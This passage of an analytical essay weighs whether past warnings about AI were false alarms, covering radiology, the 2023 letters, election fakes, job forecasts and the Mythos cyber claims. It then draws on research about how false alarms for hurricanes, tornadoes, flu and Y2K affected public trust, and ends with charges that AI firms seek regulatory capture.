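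The advice was bad. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years. Radiologists are in short supply, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55% by 2025, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

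*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton gave two reasons for the mistake. One was that hospitals do more scans when AI makes them cheaper to interpret. The other was that he had based his picture of the profession on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans.

Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. In one recent study, AI assistance cut the time to read a scan by about 31%, which would save roughly 10% of the whole job. But US radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the rest of the work grows with the number of scans, radiologists would have about 12% more work even with the AI's help (0.90 × 1.25 ≈ 1.12). American public insurance also pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading.

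Hinton's prediction about the images has held up better. The 31% figure comes from a study that Alibaba's research arm and a Chinese hospital published in *Science* in September 2026. The Chinese news site The Paper describes it in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The AI and 26 radiologists each assessed abdominal CT scans from 300 patients, and only three radiologists, all senior, did slightly better than the AI on average. In normal practice, though, the radiologists would also have had the patients' medical histories. According to the developers' own summary, *RADAR*, the AI had learned from more than 400,000 scans of this one kind.

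General-purpose AI models do worse. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 cases. A confident right answer earned points, a confident wrong one lost them, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best model scored 758, although the best model almost matched the radiologists on accuracy alone.

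Five years after Hinton's prediction, AI was not better than radiologists. After ten, it beats most of them at some kinds of scan but still makes too many confident mistakes on others. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he conceded he had spoken too broadly, and said he was wrong on timing but not direction. That is a fair description of image analysis but not of the job market, since the number of radiologists went up.

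This false alarm may also have done some harm. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. If many medical students did the same, the warning made the shortage worse.

### The two letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signers, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the labs to use the time to agree on safety rules, and they asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

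Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The labs did not pause. They have since released many models far stronger than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. This does not make the warnings clear false alarms, because the signatories did not predict that the next few models would cause a catastrophe. They gave no date or probability in either text, and the March letter was mostly a call for policy.

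Critics sometimes overlook whether a warning said that the risk was imminent. Jones writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that AI leaders have been saying for years that "unimaginable risks were imminent". Jones's evidence is a link to a news report about the extinction statement, whose signatories did not say that the risk was imminent.

Jones could make a stronger case that the pause was unnecessary. With hindsight, models somewhat stronger than GPT-4 were not dangerous enough on their own to justify one. A defender of the pause could reply that six months of safety work in 2023 might have been valuable later, when AI became much more capable, but nobody can check that yet.

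The lack of a date protects the signatories from being wrong, but it makes their statement much less useful. Governments, some of which did respond, could learn from it that many leading experts were worried, but not how worried the experts were or how long governments had to act.

### Fakes in the 2024 elections

Dozens of countries held elections in 2024, soon after convincing AI images and cloned voices had become cheap to make. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war, citing AI and the coming elections. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had predicted in 2023 that the 2024 elections would be a mess because social media companies weren't protecting people from AI fakes. These warnings had a clear deadline but usually didn't include a probability.

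AI played a small part overall in the 2024 elections, though some fakes did appear. Before the New Hampshire primary in January, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified during the year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 known uses of AI in elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

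Precautions don't seem to explain why most of the feared harm didn't occur, since anyone willing to switch tools could still have caused it. Meta estimated that its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the presidential election. The refusals surely reduced the number of fakes, but people could use other tools, such as the image generator from Musk's company xAI, which had readily drawn politicians since August 2024.

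The warning about AI fakes in elections was mostly a false alarm, at least for 2024. Some doubt remains because fact-checkers examine public posts and may never see fakes that circulate in private messages. It's also much easier to count fakes than to find out whether they changed anyone's vote.

### Job losses

In May 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has retreated further. The Decoder reports that he spent years predicting that AI would replace jobs at a frightening pace, then suggested that it may have created more jobs. The Decoder adds that research so far supports neither claim.

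Jones counts the warnings of a "blue-collar bloodbath" among those that have failed. But the best known of these warnings, Amodei's, was about office work, and the period it covers doesn't end until 2030.

If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared at a constant rate over five years, about 81% would remain after 18 months (0.5^(1.5/5)). About a fifth should therefore be gone by November 2026. AI has had no large effect on employment so far, which counts against this steady version of the forecast. This is only weak evidence against a version in which companies wait three years and then cut quickly.

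Total employment figures can also hide what happens to beginners. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) point out that AI didn't eliminate radiology but may be eliminating "the way in", because it does the routine work on which beginners used to learn. They offer this as a possibility, and they have an interest in the argument because both run training schemes for beginners. Openings for beginners are still the right thing to measure. Layoff announcements are a poorer guide. Snap and Block both gave AI as a reason for cutting thousands of staff, but a company that has hired too many people may prefer to blame AI.

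Gans draws a more hopeful lesson from the radiologists, who seemed likely to be the first workers AI would replace but are thriving. In Gans's view, this should make people somewhat less worried about other jobs.

But hiring in hospitals is a poor guide to hiring in call centres. Licensing, insurance rules and an ageing population protect radiologists' jobs but not those of most office workers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

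On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could use it to secure important software. The company claimed "a leap" in both finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

Sceptics objected at once. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a reader who said the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on several hacking tests, and that its launch had caused no disaster. Critics accused Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, of alarmism over Mythos. He reconsidered and, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered that he was "50/50 on that".

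The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" over earlier ones, at a time when AI's cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly. But the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

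The fullest check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well an AI exploits known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

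The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times that level, in May. This increase does not prove that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using it. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much on looking for flaws, a model no better than the old ones could have produced the same result.

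Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with other AI tools, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers. Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier AIs had been too. The main advantage of Mythos may be that it wastes less of people's time on flaws that aren't real or don't matter.

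Anthropic was therefore right about half of its claim, and the other half is unproven. It is harder to say whether the restriction averted any harm. The best comparison is GPT-5.5, whose launch suggests that a somewhat weaker model can be released without a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was about four months behind Mythos on Epoch's measure, and many companies were fixing flaws unusually fast at the time. Epoch expected that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

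### The critics' case and the reply

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* in 2026. Hyden compares the warnings by Anthropic staff to the supposed Maya prophecy that the world would end in 2012 and to a prediction of apocalypse by 2023 that he attributes to the climate activist Greta Thunberg. He concludes that AI companies should regulate themselves.

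People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so it's reasonable to begin with some doubt about the next one. But the comparison doesn't justify much more than that. Scholars of the Maya didn't support the Maya prophecy, whereas some of the most cited researchers in AI signed the extinction statement. Judging whether they are right requires examining their reasons.

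Jones makes a similar complaint but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Jones wants stronger regulation and calls the existential threat "very real", giving the example of rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks infrastructure. Jones objects to AI leaders crying wolf because exaggerated warnings make people less likely to believe the sound ones.

Defenders of the safety movement reply that hardly any of its well-known members predicted catastrophe from GPT-2, GPT-4 or other early models. The record largely supports them. In 2019 OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be used to produce spam and fake news. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

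Some advocates called for strict rules at levels of computing power that now look far too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed heavy safety requirements for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had already released, took about eight times as many and did no great damage. The proposal shows poor judgement about where the danger starts, though it wasn't a prediction.

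People who make no checkable predictions can't have a good record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has repeatedly declined to say when the catastrophe will come. He may be right that nobody can know, but if he gives no date, a year without a catastrophe gives outsiders almost no evidence about whether to believe him.

### The worst record and the untested warnings

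Predictions that AI would soon change society have the worst record. Hinton expected hospitals to need fewer radiologists, and many experts expected fakes to disrupt elections. AI could eventually do much of what they feared, but they misjudged what people would do with it. Hospitals ordered more scans, and people spreading political lies mostly kept to methods that already worked. Amodei's forecast about office jobs depends on the same kind of reasoning, so there is good reason to doubt its date.

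Warnings about misuse have been more accurate. OpenAI warned about GPT-2 too early but was right about where the technology was heading, and Anthropic was right that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. The people who gave these warnings had tested a particular system and mostly described what it could do.

Seven episodes are too few for a reliable score, and critics chose most of them because they looked like failures. A fair sample would include warnings that have been forgotten because they came true without attracting much attention.

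Warnings of extinction or loss of control remain untested. The harm hasn't happened, but most people who warned of it either gave no date or gave one that hasn't arrived. Jacob Coxon gave the nearest date. Hyden quotes him as saying that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. If AI is still under control then, Coxon's most aggressive scenario will have failed, but because he said "could", people may still disagree about how likely he thought it was.

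## How false alarms affect trust

A false alarm is a reason to trust the warner less next time, and how much less depends mainly on how likely they said the harm was. Someone who said a catastrophe was certain and was wrong has made a much worse mistake than someone who gave it a 5% chance. Simple arithmetic can roughly estimate how far trust should fall. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied how far it falls in practice, mostly for hurricanes and tornadoes, and their results conflict.

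### How many false alarms are worth it

Under Roulston and Smith's cost-loss rule, the villagers should respond whenever the probability of a wolf times the loss from an attack exceeds the cost of responding. If the loss is 100 times the cost, they should respond whenever the probability is above 1%.

Suppose losing the flock is 100 times as bad for the villagers as answering a shout, and the boy shouts only when the chance of a wolf is exactly 1%. About ninety-nine of every hundred shouts will be false. Answering all hundred is as bad as losing the flock once, which is the loss the villagers avoid, so they break even. When a loss is 100 times as bad as responding to a warning, up to 99 false alarms for each true one are therefore justified.

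This assumes responding prevents the whole loss. If the villagers save only half the flock on average, the threshold doubles to 2%, and they should put up with only 49 false alarms for each true one. The same caveat applies to AI, because nobody knows how much of the risk a pause or a licensing law would remove.

People who believe the same forecast can also reasonably respond in different ways. For example, two coastal households might each stand to lose $50,000 by staying through a direct hit from a hurricane. One can go to relatives inland for $100, so it should leave if the chance of a hit is above 0.2%. Leaving would cost the other $1,000 in lost wages and hotel bills, so its threshold is 2%. When the chance is 1%, the first should leave and the second should stay. A neighbour who sees the second household stay might wrongly conclude that it doesn't trust the forecaster. Similarly, a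 company and a voter can agree about the risk from AI but disagree about pausing it if a pause would cost the company a year's sales and barely affect the voter.

### How much trust should fall

Suppose a villager thinks two views of the boy are equally likely. Either he is a good judge, and each of his warnings means a 5% chance of a wolf, or he is jumpy, and the chance is only 0.1%. The boy then shouts on ten nights, and no wolf comes.

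If the boy is a good judge, the chance of ten quiet nights is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If he is jumpy, it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. By Bayes' rule, the villager's confidence that he is a good judge should now be

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.99) ≈ 38%.

So ten false alarms in a row should lower the villager's confidence from 50% to only 38%. The result is very different if the boy claimed a higher chance each time:

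| Chance of a wolf that the boy claimed each time | Chance of ten quiet nights if he was right | Villager's confidence in him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% |
| 5% | 60% | 38% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten false alarms nearly refute a boy who claimed a 50% chance of a wolf each time, but they give a villager almost no reason to doubt a boy who claimed 1%. This is a problem for people who issue warnings without giving a probability, because a friendly listener may assume they meant 1% and a hostile one may assume 50%. After ten years without a disaster, the friendly listener will trust them about as much as before, and the hostile one won't trust them at all.

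To decide whether to get out of bed, though, the villager needs to know the chance of a wolf, not just whether the boy is a good judge. In the 5% case, averaging the two views gives a chance of about 2.5% at the first warning and still about 1.9% after ten false alarms. A villager whose threshold is 1% should keep responding until the thirtieth false alarm, but one whose threshold is 2% should stop after the tenth. People can therefore be sensible to stop answering repeated warnings, and they will stop at different times if their thresholds differ.

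### Warnings that share a cause

The calculation treats each night as a separate trial, but many repeated warnings concern a single hazard. Suppose geologists warn every year for ten years that a volcano may erupt, always because they think the same magma may be rising. They put the chance that it is rising at 5%, and if it is, the volcano will erupt within the ten years. The chance of ten quiet years is then 95%, not the 60% that ten separate trials would give. If a sceptic puts the chance of rising magma at 0.1%, ten quiet years should lower an undecided listener's confidence in the geologists only from 50% to 49%, because the ten false alarms count as one.

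Many warnings that people will lose control of AI rely on the same argument, that AI much more capable than people will be hard to control. A new model that causes no catastrophe tests this argument only if it is capable enough for the argument to apply, just as cars crossing a bridge safely don't show that it will hold a lorry. But repeating the argument also adds little support for it, because if it is wrong, everyone who relies on it is wrong for the same reason.

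Extinction raises a further difficulty because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. Some philosophers conclude that survival is almost no evidence of how large the risk was. Others reply that people are more likely to be around to look if the risk was small, so survival is still some evidence of safety. The dispute matters only for disasters that leave nobody to keep records, so it doesn't excuse failed warnings about elections or jobs. People who fear extinction can still look for the smaller accidents and near misses that should come first if their theory is right.

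### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the first experiments on false alarms and published them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They were less afraid the second time, and he called this drop in fear the false alarm effect.

In some of the experiments, volunteers could also do something to protect themselves. Three warnings came before the shock, and the volunteers had three minutes to act. Breznitz found that most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. But his volunteers had little to go on except the experimenter's word, whereas people outside a laboratory can check a warning by looking at the sky or turning on the television.

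*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used a more realistic task, which Jared LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes in detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth it whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

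Most of the students also got advice from a computer program. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program advised salting, which changed the number of false alarms. The table gives the results, including what a student would have paid by always following the advice. The trust ratings run from 1 to 6.

| Program advised salt when the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Cost of always following it | Average trust |
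|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Students gave the highest trust rating to the program with the fewest false alarms, although its advice was the worst. It missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and following it cost $15,000 more than following the best program. The differences in trust were small, and students were more likely to follow the 20% and 30% programs than the one they said they trusted most. Still, a forecaster who wants people's trust has some reason to stay quiet even when the cost-loss rule justifies a warning.

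LeClerc and Joslyn also told some students the probability of freezing along with the advice. With the 20% program, this led students to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. Moving from the 20% program to the 30% one reduced false alarms but had no significant effect on trust, decisions or how often students followed the advice. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes their conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

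In the experiment, the share of warnings that were false ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the results can't show how people respond when 99% are false, a share the cost-loss rule sometimes allows.

Giving people probabilities can also backfire. In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was roughly 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was the better choice. Some people seem to treat a low probability as a reason to do nothing, which is a problem for anyone warning of a 5% chance of disaster.

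### Two hurricanes that missed

In 1996 two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, threatened South Carolina within a few months of each other. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for both, but both came ashore in North Carolina. For *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 128 residents in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops, less than two weeks after Fran.

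Of these residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% left for Fran, so the false alarm didn't stop most of them from leaving for the second storm. But Fran was stronger, and even more people might have left without the false alarm.

About 21% of the residents said they wouldn't leave for the next hurricane, but only a few of them mentioned false alarms. Most thought their home was as safe as anywhere else, and 81% of this group hadn't left for either storm. Nearly half of all the residents said their decision would depend on things like the storm's strength and path. Fewer than 2% of that group said it would depend on an order from the governor or local officials.

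Dow concluded that false alarms played only a minor role in people's decisions, but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Asked for their most reliable source, 15% to 18% of residents named the Weather Channel and only 6% to 8% named the governor's office. It's hard to say how much the false alarms contributed to this, because nobody had interviewed the same people before Bertha. Residents may instead have preferred television because it showed them the storm's position and strength, so they could judge the danger for themselves.

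So people may stop trusting a particular warner and still take the danger seriously, provided they have another way to check it. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a case where checking was harder. The evacuation siren in Carnation, Washington, a small town below a dam, repeatedly went off by mistake. One resident told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. Her distrust was reasonable because the siren had gone off when there was no danger at all, whereas a hurricane that turns north at the last moment was still dangerous when the governor gave the order.

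### What the tornado studies found

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for a cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 (*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, 2009). After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries in an area whose false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher than another's (a typical difference between areas).

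They also estimated that false alarms and short notice cause similar numbers of deaths, so the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more of one to reduce the other. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons still sees merit in forecasters' later shift towards fewer false alarms. But if the 2009 estimate is right, missed storms and shorter notice should cancel out much of the gain.

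Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe whether anyone had taken shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people whether they had. They conducted 804 telephone interviews about 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month of the event, and compared the answers with each county's three-year false alarm ratio.

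People were less likely to act in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. For each additional percentage point, the odds that someone took any protective action fell by about 2%. If half the people in a county would act, a false alarm share ten points higher would lower that to about 45%. The odds of taking shelter fell more, by about 39% for ten points.

But these people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at only 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, though in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. Their ratings didn't predict whether they acted. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or perhaps the counties differed in some other way the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result. Only 11% of the households they tried to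 reach took part, and women, white people and people over 65 were overrepresented.

Lim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US, from the summer of 2016. The actual false alarm ratio in people's counties didn't predict whether they had taken action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
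|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Deaths and injuries, 1986–2004 | Telephone interviews soon after the event | Online surveys |
| Where more warnings were false | More deaths and injuries | Fewer people acted | No clear difference |
| People who thought false alarms were common | Not measured | No clear difference | Slightly more likely to act |

### Why the findings conflict

Part of the explanation may be that false alarm rates varied little among the counties Lim and colleagues surveyed. On average, about 87% of warnings in their respondents' counties were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. If trust falls mostly as the false alarm rate rises from 50% to 80%, a survey of these counties would miss the decline.

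Cause and effect may also run the other way. Someone who shelters in the basement for half an hour is more likely to notice that no tornado came than someone who ignores the siren. This could explain why people who reported more false alarms were also more likely to have acted. Similarly, Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, but the trust may have come first. If so, someone who already dislikes AI companies will probably count more of their warnings as false alarms than an admirer who has heard the same warnings.

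People also disagree about whether a false alarm is anyone's fault. In the telephone interviews, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% as a warning without good cause, and a few thought forecasters had lied.

People's own accounts of how false alarms affect them are also inconclusive. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, about 58% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 44% said it would make them more critical, so some must have said both. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but no more anger.

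The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) states that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting action over time. That is too confident given the conflicting evidence. It seems more likely than not that frequent false alarms make people somewhat less likely to take shelter, as the casualty figures, telephone interviews and laboratory work suggest. But the effect is limited, since Americans in places where most tornado warnings are false still often take cover.

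### Swine flu in 1976 and 2009

Governments have also experienced false alarms. In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. One of them died. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

The cost-loss rule supports at least making the vaccine. If the vaccine could have prevented 100,000 deaths in a severe pandemic, and the chance of one was only 1%, it would have saved 1,000 lives on average, at a cost of $135,000 each.

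But the virus didn't spread beyond Fort Dix. A pandemic should have seemed less likely with each month of the summer, yet vaccination began in October as planned. More than 40 million people were vaccinated. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can lead to paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. The government stopped the programme in December, and the head of the federal disease control agency soon lost his job.

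Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the next health secretary, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials had also failed to settle in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Defenders of the programme had argued that a stockpile might be used too late, because flu could cross the country faster than doctors could vaccinate people. That argument is serious, but it weakens with every month in which nobody finds the virus.

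When another swine flu virus appeared in 2009, the American government ordered vaccine before deciding whether to use it. This time the virus did spread around the world, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than many had feared. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained of wasted public money and "unjustified scares and fears". In 2012 researchers estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, far more than the laboratory count, because most victims never had a test.

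The 2009 warning therefore correctly predicted a pandemic, though many planners found it wrong about the severity. Critics who called it a false alarm relied on a death count that was probably too low by a factor of at least eight.

France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 swine flu pandemic but vaccinated fewer than six million people, and the health minister became a target of jokes. The state had about a billion surgical masks in storage at the time, but only about 117 million when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020. The stockpile shrank partly because the government decided that employers should store masks for their own staff, but the ridicule may also have made large stockpiles harder to defend.

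Fineberg, who had reviewed the 1976 programme, led the World Health Organization's review of the 2009 pandemic. Politicians were complaining of too much preparation for that pandemic, but the review concluded in 2011 that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe flu pandemic.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the new year as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. Programmers spent years correcting the code, at an estimated cost of $300 billion or more worldwide, and very little went wrong when the date came.

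Defenders of the Y2K effort call it the clearest case of the preparedness paradox. Unlike most such cases, it allows a comparison, because countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less and also had few serious problems.

No country that had prepared badly lost its power grid, which is good evidence against the most alarming predictions. But comparing these countries with better-prepared ones can't show what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Companies that sold software around the world fixed it for all their customers, including those in countries that had barely started. Late starters could also copy methods that others had paid to develop, and some of them depended less on computers.

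The year 2000 computer fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, got women's ages wrong because of the date change, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. An American spy satellite system also stopped processing information properly for a few days.

The best verdict on the Y2K warning is that it was right about the fault and that some of the work was necessary, but that the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated. People who remember only that no collapse happened will think of it as a false alarm, while people who spent 1999 correcting code will remember it as a success, so the two groups will probably draw different lessons from it about AI.

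### From households to officials

Most of this evidence comes from households that face a familiar danger. The weather service had issued about 13 tornado warnings per county over five years in the area that Lim and colleagues studied. Even people whose own county had only false alarms knew that tornadoes kill people, and correct warnings elsewhere helped maintain trust in the system. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so warnings of one have no correct alarms to offset the false ones. Trust in those warnings could therefore fall faster than trust in tornado warnings.

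False alarms about AI can also lead to greater losses than false tornado warnings. A family that shelters from a tornado loses half an hour, while a government that slows down AI may lose economic growth or a lead over China, which it can't simply recover once the danger has passed. Because officials have more to lose by acting, they need stronger evidence of danger, and they may have good reason to stop responding after fewer false alarms. But many useful precautions, such as testing models or planning for an emergency, require little sacrifice compared with a pause, and officials could sensibly continue those through a long run of false alarms.

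Households learn from the warnings they receive, but few ministers stay in office long enough to hear the same warning ten times. They are more likely to know one or two famous stories, such as the 1976 vaccine programme or the French masks. A story in which someone lost their job may affect them more than a dozen warnings that came to nothing, whatever the probabilities are. Such stories may also make people afraid to give warnings.

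A government can therefore learn almost nothing about AI from the size of the tornado effect. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people choose better when they hear a probability with the advice, and this is more likely to apply, although nobody has shown that ministers respond as students do. Dow found that people look for other evidence when they doubt the warner. That probably applies as well, since officials have more time and more experts to consult than a family facing a hurricane.

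A minister who hears a tenth warning about AI can ask whether it relies on new evidence, such as METR's measurements at Anthropic, or repeats the argument behind the first nine. If it repeats the argument, the minister has no new reason to believe it, but also shouldn't count the first nine warnings as nine separate failures.

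## Who gives the warning and what they stand to gain

A minister who can't judge the evidence for a warning will often judge the person who gives it. People mostly ask whether the source knows the subject and whether it has a reason to mislead them. In a 1951 experiment at Yale, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. An article on whether a nuclear submarine was feasible came either from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More than three times as many students moved towards an article's view when they had reason to trust the source. A month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument and forgot who had made it.

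AI company staff score high on competence because they work with models that nobody outside has seen. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside the companies. Staff score low on motive because their employers sell AI and many of them own shares. It's hard to raise one score without lowering the other, since a researcher who quits to escape the conflict of interest also loses access to the newest models.

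Industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did with cancer. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) expected AI developers to do the same, because regulation threatens their livelihoods. When a company says its own technology might kill everyone, a listener can treat this as an admission against interest, which normally deserves more trust, or look for a way the company gains from saying it.

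### The charge of self-interest

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that AI was a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

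Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In the version Sacks had in mind, a company frightens the government into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics" and lists ways in which Anthropic was working with the administration. But the text of a rule is better evidence of who would gain from it than shared goals or government contracts. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500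 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to crushing startups. A company could still support one mild law while hoping for a harsher one later.

Republican lawmakers made similar charges in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", as Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports. Senator Rick Scott recalled that when he was governor of Florida, businesses often asked him to regulate them, which he took to mean "I don't want any competition". Senator Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. Sacks went further, suggesting that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Anthropic's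 interest in regulation can't prove that claim, though evidence such as messages or payments could.

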